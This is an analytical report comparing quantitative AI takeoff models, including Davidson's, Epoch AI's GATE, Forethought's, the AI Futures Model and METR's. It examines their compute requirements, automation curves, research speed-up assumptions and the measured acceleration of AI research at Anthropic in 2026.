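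Both modellers also let AI make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when it runs, for example to reason for longer. Epoch AI assumes that a 100-fold increase in running compute can replace a 10-fold increase in training compute, up to a limit of a 100,000-fold increase in running compute. A training run of 10^34 effective FLOP is then enough for full automation, and automation starts to rise at a run of about 10^28 (own calculation). The gap between the start of the rise and full automation stays equally wide in orders of magnitude, but a developer reaches both points sooner.

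Davidson expects a similar saving of one to three orders of magnitude. He estimates that by the time a company could afford a 10^36 FLOP training run, there would be enough chips to run about ten trillion human-level AIs. A developer could instead train a smaller system and use some of those chips to run it for longer on each task. Including this option brings full automation forward by about five years in his best-guess scenario.

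### Evidence for the two numbers

The training requirements in both models come mainly from comparisons with biology. To estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system, Cotra used quantities such as the computation a human brain performs and the computation that evolution performed. The estimates span many orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI's range for GATE runs from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP.

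The gap has even weaker support. Davidson combined several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and two more improvements of that size might be enough to cross the gap | about 5 |
| AI seems likely to master some language benchmarks with about 10,000 times less compute than others, and economic tasks vary more than benchmarks | more than 4 |
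| A 10% larger human brain goes with about 5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times as large might add 120 | 1 to 2 |
| The hardest tasks may need training in which each attempt lasts a month instead of ten seconds | more than 5 |
| Companies find it hard to automate only part of a job, so useful partial automation may need AI that is nearly good enough for the whole job | smaller |
| AI trained with 10^27 effective FLOP would probably still fall short of 20% automation | less than 9 |

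Davidson also gives an upper limit of 7.5 orders of magnitude, based on a requirement of 10^36 FLOP and a largest training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Those numbers actually differ by 11.5 orders of magnitude (own calculation). The error does not affect his range, because the limit of nine comes from a separate guess.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's work, objects to how he combined this evidence because several of the figures are lower bounds, and the largest lower bound should be used rather than the average. The review also argues against measuring progress within a single skill. For example, only the best Go players earn a living from the game, so the compute needed to go from beginner to champion overstates the range that matters economically. Measuring a single skill also misses how much harder some kinds of work are for AI than others.

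On this view, comparisons between different kinds of task are better evidence, and the differences may add up. If the hardest language task needs 10,000 times as much compute as the easiest, and learning by trial and error needs another 10,000 times as much, the full gap could exceed eight orders of magnitude. The objection to averaging is sound and suggests that four orders of magnitude is too few, although the difficulty of automating parts of jobs is a reason to expect a smaller gap. The reviewer still thought there was a good chance of a much faster takeoff than Davidson predicted, because a new training or prompting method might take AI across the whole gap at once.

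The review also questions whether a single software multiplier applies at all scales. In one set of experiments, transformers, the design behind modern language models, had a larger advantage over an older type of neural network as scale increased. If that pattern continued from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, a fixed multiplier would understate the benefit of one such design change about 150-fold. AI would then cross the gap with less physical compute than the models predict.

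Epoch AI set its gap fraction differently. It noted that several studies predict substantial automation over the next decade, and that a decade of growth at recent rates would increase compute by about five orders of magnitude, to roughly 10^30.5 FLOP. It then assumed that automation starts to rise at that level of compute. But if the studies are right that much of the automation happens during the decade, the rise should start earlier and the gap should be wider.

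The low end of Epoch AI's range is based on the opinions of AI researchers who expect rapid gains from small increases in scale. Epoch AI takes this to mean that scaling up by two orders of magnitude would take AI from insignificance to half the economy. The resulting range of 0.4 to 0.8 for the fraction corresponds to gaps of 4.3 to 8.6 orders of magnitude at the default training requirement (own calculation). The range therefore excludes the gaps of one to three orders of magnitude that produce many of Davidson's fastest takeoffs, unless the user also lowers the training requirement.

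### When harder late tasks make early tasks easier

The way Davidson's code spaces the points on the curve has a strange side effect. Suppose a forecaster decides that the most difficult tasks need very large amounts of trial-and-error training and raises the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP. Nothing has changed the forecaster's view of easier tasks, so 20% automation stays at 10^32. The gap is now seven orders of magnitude, and the unit that spaces the points grows from 3.7 to 10. The rest of the curve moves as follows (own calculations from the code's formula):

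| Share of tasks AI can do | Original curve | With harder late tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7 × 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^29 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3.2 × 10^30 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10^33 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

The compute needed for 5% automation falls 12-fold, only because the forecaster now thinks the last tasks are harder to automate. In the Full Takeoff Model, investors "wake up" to AI's potential at 6% automation and then spend much more on it. The lower compute requirement brings this wake-up forward by about two and a half years, and the earlier spending means 20% automation also comes sooner.

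One proposed fix keeps the early points at fixed fractions of the compute needed for 20% automation. In the example, wake-up then stays where it was and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. But this version also raises the compute needed for 50% automation to about 5 × 10^36 FLOP, 50 times Davidson's value (own calculation), so some of the extra time may come from the harder middle tasks and not from the change to the early ones.

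The effect also works in reverse. If a new technique could take AI straight from 20% to full automation, the gap would almost disappear, and Davidson's formula would move all the earlier tasks up to about 10^32 FLOP. Wake-up would come three years later, even though the early tasks were no harder. Takeoff would last just over nine months, and the repaired curve changes this by only about a month. The flaw therefore seems to matter more for wide gaps and for milestone dates than for the length of a very fast takeoff.

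A reasonable defence of Davidson's spacing is that if tasks above the 20% mark are close together in difficulty, tasks below it probably are too. This makes sense when one cause, such as the cost of reorganising jobs, affects the whole range, but not when the new information concerns only the hardest tasks. The curve also conflicts with Davidson's own view that the distance from about 1% to 20% automation is at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. In the best-guess case, the code assigns two orders of magnitude to everything below 20% and four to everything above it.

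GATE does not have this problem. If a user raises the training requirement and keeps the start of the rise fixed, every later task takes more compute to automate, including those between 10% and 20%. If the user instead leaves the gap fraction at 55%, raising the requirement by three orders of magnitude also raises the start by about 1.4 orders (own calculation).

### Time horizons in the AI Futures Model

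The AI Futures Model replaces brain comparisons with a benchmark. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the coding tasks it can complete at a chosen success rate, judged by how long they take skilled people. The AI Futures Project uses the trend in this measure to set the compute for its Automated Coder milestone:

1. It converts the trend in time horizons over calendar time into a trend over effective compute.
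2. It chooses a time horizon at which AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. Lifland's estimate is about 130 years of human work.
3. It extends the trend until it reaches that horizon, which gives the effective compute for the Automated Coder.
4. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve reaches 100% at the Automated Coder and matches an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.

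The width of the gap therefore comes from the fit rather than being set directly. The curve covers only coding, not research taste.

A logistic curve flattens near its ceiling and never reaches it. The AI Futures Project sets the ceiling at 105%, so the curve passes 100% at a finite level of compute. METR's simpler model sets it at 100%, so AI never automates all AI research in that model. Going from 90% to 99% automation there takes slightly more orders of magnitude of compute than going from 50% to 90% (own calculation).

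The shapes of the curves also affect how long each part of a takeoff would last. Going from 20% to 50% automation takes 43% of the orders of magnitude of compute needed to go from 20% to 100% in the Full Takeoff Model, 38% in GATE and 30% in the AI Futures Model's coding curve (own calculations). If the total increase from 20% to 100% were the same in each model and compute grew at the same steady rate, the last half of the tasks would take longest to automate in the AI Futures Model.

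The position of the Automated Coder depends heavily on the time horizon it is judged to require. Kokotajlo asks whether one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The two are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years at the recent pace of one doubling every four months (own calculation).

Modellers must also judge whether each doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of progress. The AI Futures Project expects doublings to get easier, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. This is plausible, but it is unclear from the data when doublings should start getting easier. If every doubling takes the same amount of progress and Kokotajlo's other parameters are unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives five years later, in 2034. If the horizon also keeps doubling every four months,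 it arrives in 2030.

Forethought's main simulation and the AI 2027 takeoff forecast both start too late to need an automation curve. Of Forethought's two versions, only the variant that starts from today's AI covers the approach to full automation, with a gradually increasing speed-up. The difference between the two versions' limits on software progress implies about four orders of magnitude of progress before full automation (own calculation). The AI Futures Project considers this gradual speed-up a less reasonable way to set starting conditions than simulating the whole path.

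### How the anchors have held up by late 2026

Forecasts based on crude comparisons with the brain have a surprisingly good record, according to the AI Futures Project. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used such comparisons to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. The roboticist Hans Moravec did less well. In 1988 he predicted it for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. But these forecasters compared computers with the brain's operations per second, not with the compute needed to *train* a similar system, so their record only loosely supports a requirement of 10^36 FLOP.

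That number now looks too high. By a rough extrapolation, the largest training runs at the end of 2026 would use between 2 × 10^28 and 7 × 10^29 effective FLOP in Davidson's units (own calculation). This starts from Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for the start of 2025, then adds compute growth at the pace Epoch assumes and software progress since 2020, with a doubling time of eight to 16 months. Davidson's best-guess curve has AI automating nothing before 10^30 effective FLOP, yet METR estimates that AI already makes some researchers nearly three times as productive.

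This does not quite refute the curve. Modern systems also reason at length before they answer, which Davidson estimates could be worth one to three orders of magnitude of training compute. Research is also easier to automate than the wider economy in his model. He calculated that AI able to automate 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output. Revenue at the leading AI companies was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and growing about fourfold annually, so on that trend it was still well below $500 billion in late 2026. However, revenue understates AI's contribution, and Davidson's measure includes tasks that companies could readily automate but have not yet.

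The AI Futures Project's November forecast gives a 35–65% chance of expert-dominating AI before 2028, which conflicts more sharply with the old anchor. The same extrapolation puts the largest training runs at only about 10^29 to 6 × 10^30 effective FLOP by the end of 2027 (own calculation). Unless AI speeds up progress far beyond the trend, AI that good by then would mean the training requirement is at least five orders of magnitude below Davidson's best guess. Kokotajlo's preferred requirement when the report came out was 3 × 10^29, with a gap of only two orders of magnitude, since a requirement that low leaves little room for a wide gap.

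The time-horizon anchor has tracked events more closely, though forecasts based on it have been both too early and too late. In 2025, time horizons at the 80% success rate grew more slowly than the AI 2027 modellers had expected, which accounted for more than half a year of the delay in their December forecast. Progress was then faster than the new model predicted. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

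The measurements also have weaknesses. The people who set the human times for METR's longer tasks tended to be more skilled, so a doubling of the horizon does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Because of the way METR fits its curve, an AI system can get better at some tasks and receive a shorter time horizon. Longer tasks also cost far more to build and time, and Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have almost stopped measuring horizons by 2027.

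By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had supplemented its time-horizon forecasts with forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up coding (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo had already argued that uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if enough data existed. Uplift measures the effect on AI research directly, so modellers don't have to guess how many years of human work an AI must be able to do before it can replace a coding team.

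## How much research speeds up when AI does it

Two of the takeoff models use the research speed-up from AI as an input. Forethought samples values from 2 to 32 for the moment when AI takes over AI research. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast starts at 5 and rises to 2,000. In the Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model, the simulation calculates the speed-up from assumptions about automation and research skill.

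The two sets of numbers also have different baselines. Forethought compares the new pace with the pace in 2020–2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare it with the pace human researchers would achieve at the same point in time without AI. Improvements get harder to find, so unaided humans would progress more slowly in the later stages. A 250-fold speed-up in the AI 2027 forecast therefore probably means less than 250 times the pace of 2024.

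### Forethought's range of 2 to 32

The median speed-up in Forethought's simulation is 8. Doubling the speed-up makes the whole software intelligence explosion happen twice as fast, so the assumed range alone changes takeoff duration by a factor of 16 (own calculation).

Forethought collected these estimates of how much software progress would speed up with 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast:

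| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Survey of researchers: total effect | 10 |
| Same survey: separate gains multiplied together | 28 |
| Poll on working with less compute | 21 |
| AI 2027's list of separate gains | 5 for a superhuman coder, 417 for a superhuman AI researcher |
| Research formula | 15 |

The 10 and the 28 are both based on estimates that five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave in March 2024. Their direct guesses for the speed-up in overall AI progress had a geometric mean of about 5. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs, the combined figure was 14. Forethought doubled both numbers because it attributes half of AI progress to software. The same people's two estimates differed threefold, so probably none of them held a firm view.

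The 21 comes from the AI 2027 forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland polled six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work 60% as fast with a tenth of their compute. The forecasters lowered this to 40%, reasoning that researchers at leading companies depend more on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thought, and so progresses about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by a guessed factor of 3, giving 21. Using the researchers' median of 60% instead would give about 42 (own calculation).

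The formula is Forethought's usual research equation, with labour's share α at 0.5 and the parallel exponent λ at 0.6. Only extra researchers get in one another's way, so λ applies to their number but not to their speed:

- 30 times as many researchers: 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8
- 30 times the thinking speed: 30^0.5 = 5.5

Multiplying these gives a speed-up of 15. (Forethought prints the first exponent as α^λ, which would make the first factor 9.4, but its answer of 2.8 requires α × λ.) The result depends heavily on labour's share. The speed-up is 6 with a share of one third, which is closer to labour's share of AI companies' spending, and 45 with the 70% typical of research across the economy. If the parallel penalty applied to faster thinking as well as to extra researchers, the formula would give 7.7, almost exactly the median that Forethought chose (own calculations).

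Forethought also mentions a thought experiment in which an AI company has a thirtieth of its researchers and each thinks a thirtieth as fast. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have the labour of about one person. By the formula, it would still progress at a fifteenth of its former pace (own calculation), which seems far too fast. This doesn't show that 15 is too low for AI, because if labour and compute are complements, removing labour slows research much more than adding labour speeds it up.

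Forethought set its median at 8, below nearly all of these estimates, because weaker AI systems will have made the easiest improvements before AI can take over research completely. This is a sensible reason for a lower median, but the evidence doesn't support 8 in particular.

### The speed-ups in the AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned a speed-up to each of their four milestones.

| Milestone reached | Research speed-up | Human-only time to the next milestone | Calendar time to the next milestone |
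|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The forecasters expected a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times as fast but research only 5 times as fast, because researchers would still wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They built up the 5 from separate guesses:

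- A company could give all its compute to its most valuable project for a while, instead of spreading it over several teams that need time to write code (1.5 to 3 times as fast).
- Researchers could run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2).
- They could waste less compute on bugs and on runs that should have stopped early (1.2 to 2).
- Each experiment could test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5).
- Identical AI copies would share blind spots (0.8 to 1).

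Together, these give 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded down to 5. The same method gave 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which they rejected as too high. That is a reason to distrust the 5 as well.

Kokotajlo and Lifland based the 25 on two other calculations, which gave 26 and 24. The first multiplies the 7 and the 3 described above by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, then roughly halves the result as a penalty for lack of diversity. The second starts with the survey answer of 5, doubles it to cover software alone, and multiplies by the same 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland found the agreement surprising, but both calculations share the 2.5, and only the first includes the diversity penalty. Applying the penalty to the second as well would reduce the 24 to about 12 (own calculation).

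The 2.5 comes from eight of the forecasters' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely by researchers as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by median researchers. Research taste alone accounted for a factor of about 3.25. A superintelligent AI researcher is two of these median-to-best gaps above the best human, which multiplies the speed-up by 3.25², or roughly 10, from 25 to 250. The forecasters multiplied the speed-up by another 8 for artificial superintelligence.

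### Where 4, 19 and 95 years come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland based the human-only times on a guess about what a superhuman coder would lack. They gave a 15% chance that it would already be a superhuman AI researcher. They gave a 25% chance that it would need only new training environments, which humans would take about two years to build, and a 60% chance that it would need much more training compute or new scientific ideas, which would take humans about five years. They summarised the last two cases as a median delay of four years.

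The 19 years follow from a rule that each doubling of cumulative research effort improves AI researchers by a fixed factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it would take ten years of research at the 2025 rate to reach an AI as good as the median researcher, and five more to match the best researcher. Total effort would grow from 10 years to 15 between those two levels, a factor of 1.5. The next step, to a superintelligent AI researcher, is twice as large, so effort must grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, to 33.75 years, about 19 more than before. They took the last step to be about one and a half times as large as that one.

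Everything after the first milestone therefore depends on that guess of five years. If the guess were ten years, the 19 years would become 60. By the same rule, the last step would grow from about 80 years to 560 (own calculation; the forecasters' simulation gives 95 years, not 80, because it samples the inputs at random).

To convert human research time H into calendar time, the forecasters let the speed-up rise exponentially from v₁ at one milestone to v₂ at the next. If it rises with the share of the work completed, the calendar time is

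T = H × (1 − v₁/v₂) / (v₁ × ln(v₂/v₁))

This gives 0.3 years for the step that takes humans 19 years and 0.16 years for the 95-year step, both the same as the published medians (own calculation). Halving every speed-up would double every duration. But the simulation uses fixed speed-ups, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among its limitations. Their published range for the arrival of superintelligence, already more than seventy years wide, therefore excludes uncertainty about the speed-ups, which is one of the largest uncertainties.

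### Research taste instead of milestone guesses

In the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project replaced the guessed speed-ups with an estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. A top researcher's choice of experiments is worth 3.7 times as much as a median researcher's. Each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies AI's taste by about 1.8. At that rate, AI needs about 2.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from the median researcher's taste to the top researcher's (own calculations).

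A superintelligent AI researcher is again two such gaps above the top human, so its taste is worth about 14 times as much and takes another 4.6 orders of magnitude to reach. Over that range, progress becomes about 28 times harder at the model's median value for how fast ideas get harder to find (own calculations). Better taste offsets only half of that, and more compute and better coding must offset the rest.

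No one has measured how fast AI's research taste improves, so the project estimated the slope from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various other measures. This is better than guessing how long an unaided company would need, because it uses observable data. But skills with good historical data tend to have clear scores and quick feedback, which also make them easier to train. Choosing a research direction has neither, since a researcher may wait months to learn whether a choice was good and never find out what the alternatives would have produced. A slope taken from other skills could therefore be too steep.

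Extrapolating beyond the best humans is even harder. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued in the AI 2027 forecast that taste could improve at least a thousandfold beyond the top human level. They reasoned that researchers differ widely even near the top, with no sign of a ceiling, and that evolution searched only a small part of the space of possible minds. They admitted that this is like wading into the sea and guessing how deep it gets miles from shore.

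The absence of a ceiling among humans is decent evidence that AI can become somewhat better than the best researcher, but much weaker evidence that each further tenfold increase in effective compute will keep multiplying taste by 1.8. Better taste helps by finding more valuable experiments, but even perfect taste can only pick the best ones available, and valuable experiments may run short.

Speed-up also becomes less clearly defined at high levels. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI may eventually make discoveries that unaided humans never would, which would make the speed-up for those discoveries infinite. A figure such as 2,000 then averages ordinary acceleration with research that has no human pace to compare it with.

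### METR's model without superhuman taste

METR built its simpler model in February 2026 partly to see how much of the AI Futures Model's result survives without these assumptions. It has eight parameters instead of 33 and treats taste as part of ordinary research work. The growth of software efficiency S depends on human labour L, compute C and the share f of research tasks that AI can do:

growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

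If tasks can't substitute for one another, automating 90% of them is equivalent to having ten times as many researchers. The resulting speedup is smaller, because this multiplier is raised to the power α, which is less than 1. The middle of METR's ranges gives an α of about 0.21, so 99% automation makes software progress about 2.6 times as fast. With the highest α in those ranges, progress is no more than 5 times as fast (own calculations).

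The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have software at least 1,000 times as efficient and research output 300 to 3,000 times as high. Most of the increase in research output comes from compute. METR assumes that compute grows roughly a thousandfold by 2035, which alone would multiply research output by about 100 (own calculation).

The predicted date of 99% automation is fairly robust. According to METR, it would fall after 2036 only if automation were slow and returns also worsened rapidly. METR avoided using time horizons because, in the AI Futures Model, changing one uncertain assumption about them can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

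METR treats these results as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of how fast takeoff will be afterwards, and accepts that superhuman research taste could make takeoff much faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already argued against limits of the form 1/(1 − f). If researchers spend half their time running experiments and AI doesn't speed up that half, progress can still more than double if AI chooses much better experiments. The argument is sound, but it depends on how much better AI's taste can become than human taste.

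### More code is not the same as faster progress

Three quantities are easy to confuse when AI companies describe how much AI helps them: how much code they produce, how productive their researchers are, and how fast their AI improves. METR estimates that producing eight times as much code makes researchers 2.8 times as productive. Under Forethought's exponents, that gain makes software progress 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast, depending on whether it works like extra researchers or faster ones. If software accounts for half of AI progress and compute keeps growing as before, overall progress is only 18% to 34% faster (own calculations).

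Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding alone vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026, the average was 4 times. Kokotajlo settled on 2 times for August 2026 and expected coding to be about 20 times as fast once AI could replace a whole coding team. He assumed that the gain above 1 would double every five months, so the speedup would reach 20 times in May 2028.

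In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The report weakens forecasts in which automated coding alone greatly speeds up AI progress, though it may already be out of date. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

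OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If AI could do 46% of *all* research tasks, then under METR's simple model researchers would be 1.85 times as productive and software progress would be about 14% faster (own calculation). The true share could be lower, because staff choose which tasks to hand over, or higher, because agents also help with tasks they cannot finish alone.

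*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these company data with forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Extrapolations from benchmarks give lengths 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the AI 2027 scenario's lengths are more than 100 times as long. This is strong evidence that benchmark time horizons don't measure real research ability. It is weaker evidence against estimates of the speed-up, because researchers can work much faster with AI that still needs frequent help.

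### The measured acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, staffing and training compute and interviewing about 15 employees. METR measured progress on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and about 29 a year after that. METR estimates that progress sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

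METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues add 80% of the extra 0.9 to the normal pace of 1, and calculate that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

The 1.7 estimate could easily be wrong. As Lorica notes, the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 if models from other companies are included. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in each case, its contribution is between 1.1 and 2.5, and about 1.3 with the other companies' models (own calculations). Most of the tasks also have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning closely because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

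Even so, the central estimate is hard to reconcile with the models. If software normally accounts for half of progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires software to improve 2.4 times as fast. That is almost half of what Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from a superhuman coder. Researchers would have to be 6 to 18 times as productive to achieve this under Forethought's exponents, and more than 60 times as productive with the middle value of α in METR's simple model (own calculations). METR's own estimate for some researchers is only 2.8 times. Either research labour matters more than it does in these models, or something other than AI labour explains more of the acceleration than METR guessed. Software may also account for more than half of normal progress, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

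Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that compute for experiments probably drove part of the acceleration, since METR's clearest finding concerned only compute for *training*. If so, the 80% guess is too high.

A single jump in capability could also look like a change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter who redrew METR's graph found that it fits well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase in growth, the speed-up would be 1.5 (own calculation). This reading is reasonable, but it still leaves a substantial acceleration after the jump.

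Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

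### What the AI Futures Project changed in November

The 1.7 surprised the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive simulations, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had given a chance of under 4% that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November 2026. Kokotajlo had also put only even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that one will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They used several methods:

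| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of their own productivity gains | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain an acceleration | some time in 2027 |
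| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic, and some rely on its employees' reports of their own productivity. The extrapolations of taste, productivity and task automation also leave out any further acceleration, which would make the dates earlier.

To get the February date, the project kept its existing parameter ranges and discarded every simulation that failed to match the measured acceleration. This favours combinations of parameters that give AI strong research ability early. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. When the project also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly than in most simulations that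 reach 1.7.

Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically right. But a model that gave the observed result less than a 4% chance may have the wrong structure, and the few simulations that match the result could do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for changes to the parameters and modelling that would explain the error, but reached no strong conclusions. Extrapolating research taste is safer than using the filtered result because it requires fewer assumptions about what happens next, though it still relies on a slope that nobody has measured directly.

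The update is compatible with the project's earlier scoring of AI 2027, which covers progress since 2025 on measures such as benchmark scores, while the 1.7 is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research now. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By November they judged AI's acceleration of research to be five months ahead of the scenario.

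Tadepalli's broader objection is that many people who expect a slow takeoff think the difficulty comes after AI has automated AI research, when it has to master other work for which data are scarce. METR measured progress towards that automation, so a speed-up of 1.7 is weak evidence about whether AI will overcome the later difficulty. It is even weaker evidence about the AI 2027 forecast's speed-ups of 250 and 2,000, which apply to AI far better than any human researcher.

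## Starting growth rates, compute growth and limits to efficiency

An eightfold research speed-up produces much faster progress in a model with a high starting growth rate than in one with a low rate. Modellers also have to assume how many chips companies will have during takeoff and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. These settings usually get less attention than returns to research, although modellers' estimates of them differ by larger factors.

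### How fast software was already improving

Software starts out doubling every 2.5 years in the Full Takeoff Model and every three months in Forethought's simulation, which is ten times as fast. Much of the gap exists because the modellers define a doubling differently.

Davidson himself uses a faster rate, about one doubling a year, when he argues that superintelligence would soon follow full automation. Rising research budgets explain little of the difference, because human effort alone shortens his doubling time only to about 2.2 years, even after investors notice AI's potential.

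Epoch AI starts *GATE* with software efficiency growing at 70% a year. In the model's equation, 70% is a continuous rate, which doubles efficiency in just under 12 months (own calculation). If it were ordinary annual growth, doubling would take 16 months. From 2020 to 2025, efficiency would improve 33-fold at the continuous rate but only 13- to 14-fold at the annual rate, so any conversion of GATE's training requirement between 2020 and 2025 software is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

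Forethought reaches three months in two steps from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months:

- It shortens this to six months, because the estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run.
- It halves the six months to three, because it measures software in extra parallel workers.

The second step changes only the unit. Measured as training efficiency, Forethought's software doubles every six months instead of every three, so it improves twice as fast as GATE's, not four times, and five times as fast as Davidson's, not ten. Forethought's returns to research include the same conversion, so a modeller who combined the three-month figure with another model's returns would mix two units.

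The starting growth rate has little effect on Forethought's results because they are measured in years of progress at the recent pace, so a slower starting rate also makes a "year of progress" smaller. With Forethought's median settings, three years of progress take about 7.4 months if software had been doubling every three months, and about 8.2 months if it had been doubling every six (own calculation). In the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, AI must reach a fixed level of effective compute, so a slower starting rate directly delays reaching that level.

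The AI Futures Project calculates software growth from projected series for compute and human research staff. It reports that software supplies most of the progress towards human-level AI in most of its simulations. Its earlier timelines model contained a mistake about the starting rate: it assumed that exponential software growth never gets harder to sustain, so a lasting doubling of research speed would have permanently doubled the growth rate. Correcting this, together with lowering estimates of how much early AI helps, made the median date for a superhuman coder about two years later.

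Newer evidence suggests that all the starting rates are too low when measured as training efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, or doubles every 4.6 months. The yearly factors and Ho et al.'s doubling time below are this report's calculations.

| Source | Software doubles every | Improvement per year |
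|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | 2.5 years | 1.3-fold |
| GATE | 12 months | 2-fold |
| Forethought, as training efficiency | 6 months | 4-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 4.6 months | 6-fold |
| Forethought, as parallel workers | 3 months | 16-fold |

Forethought's 16-fold rate is lower than Ho and colleagues' estimate of sixfold a year when both are expressed in Forethought's unit. Forethought's conversion would turn sixfold into 36-fold (own calculation).

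A rate measured over a few recent years may also not hold for the next few. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suspected that progress had sped up since 2024 because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. He expected this boost to fade once reinforcement learning took up most of the computation used for training. Progress in 2026 was faster than his model predicted, so the slowdown had not come when he expected, but a one-off boost could still explain part of the recent rate.

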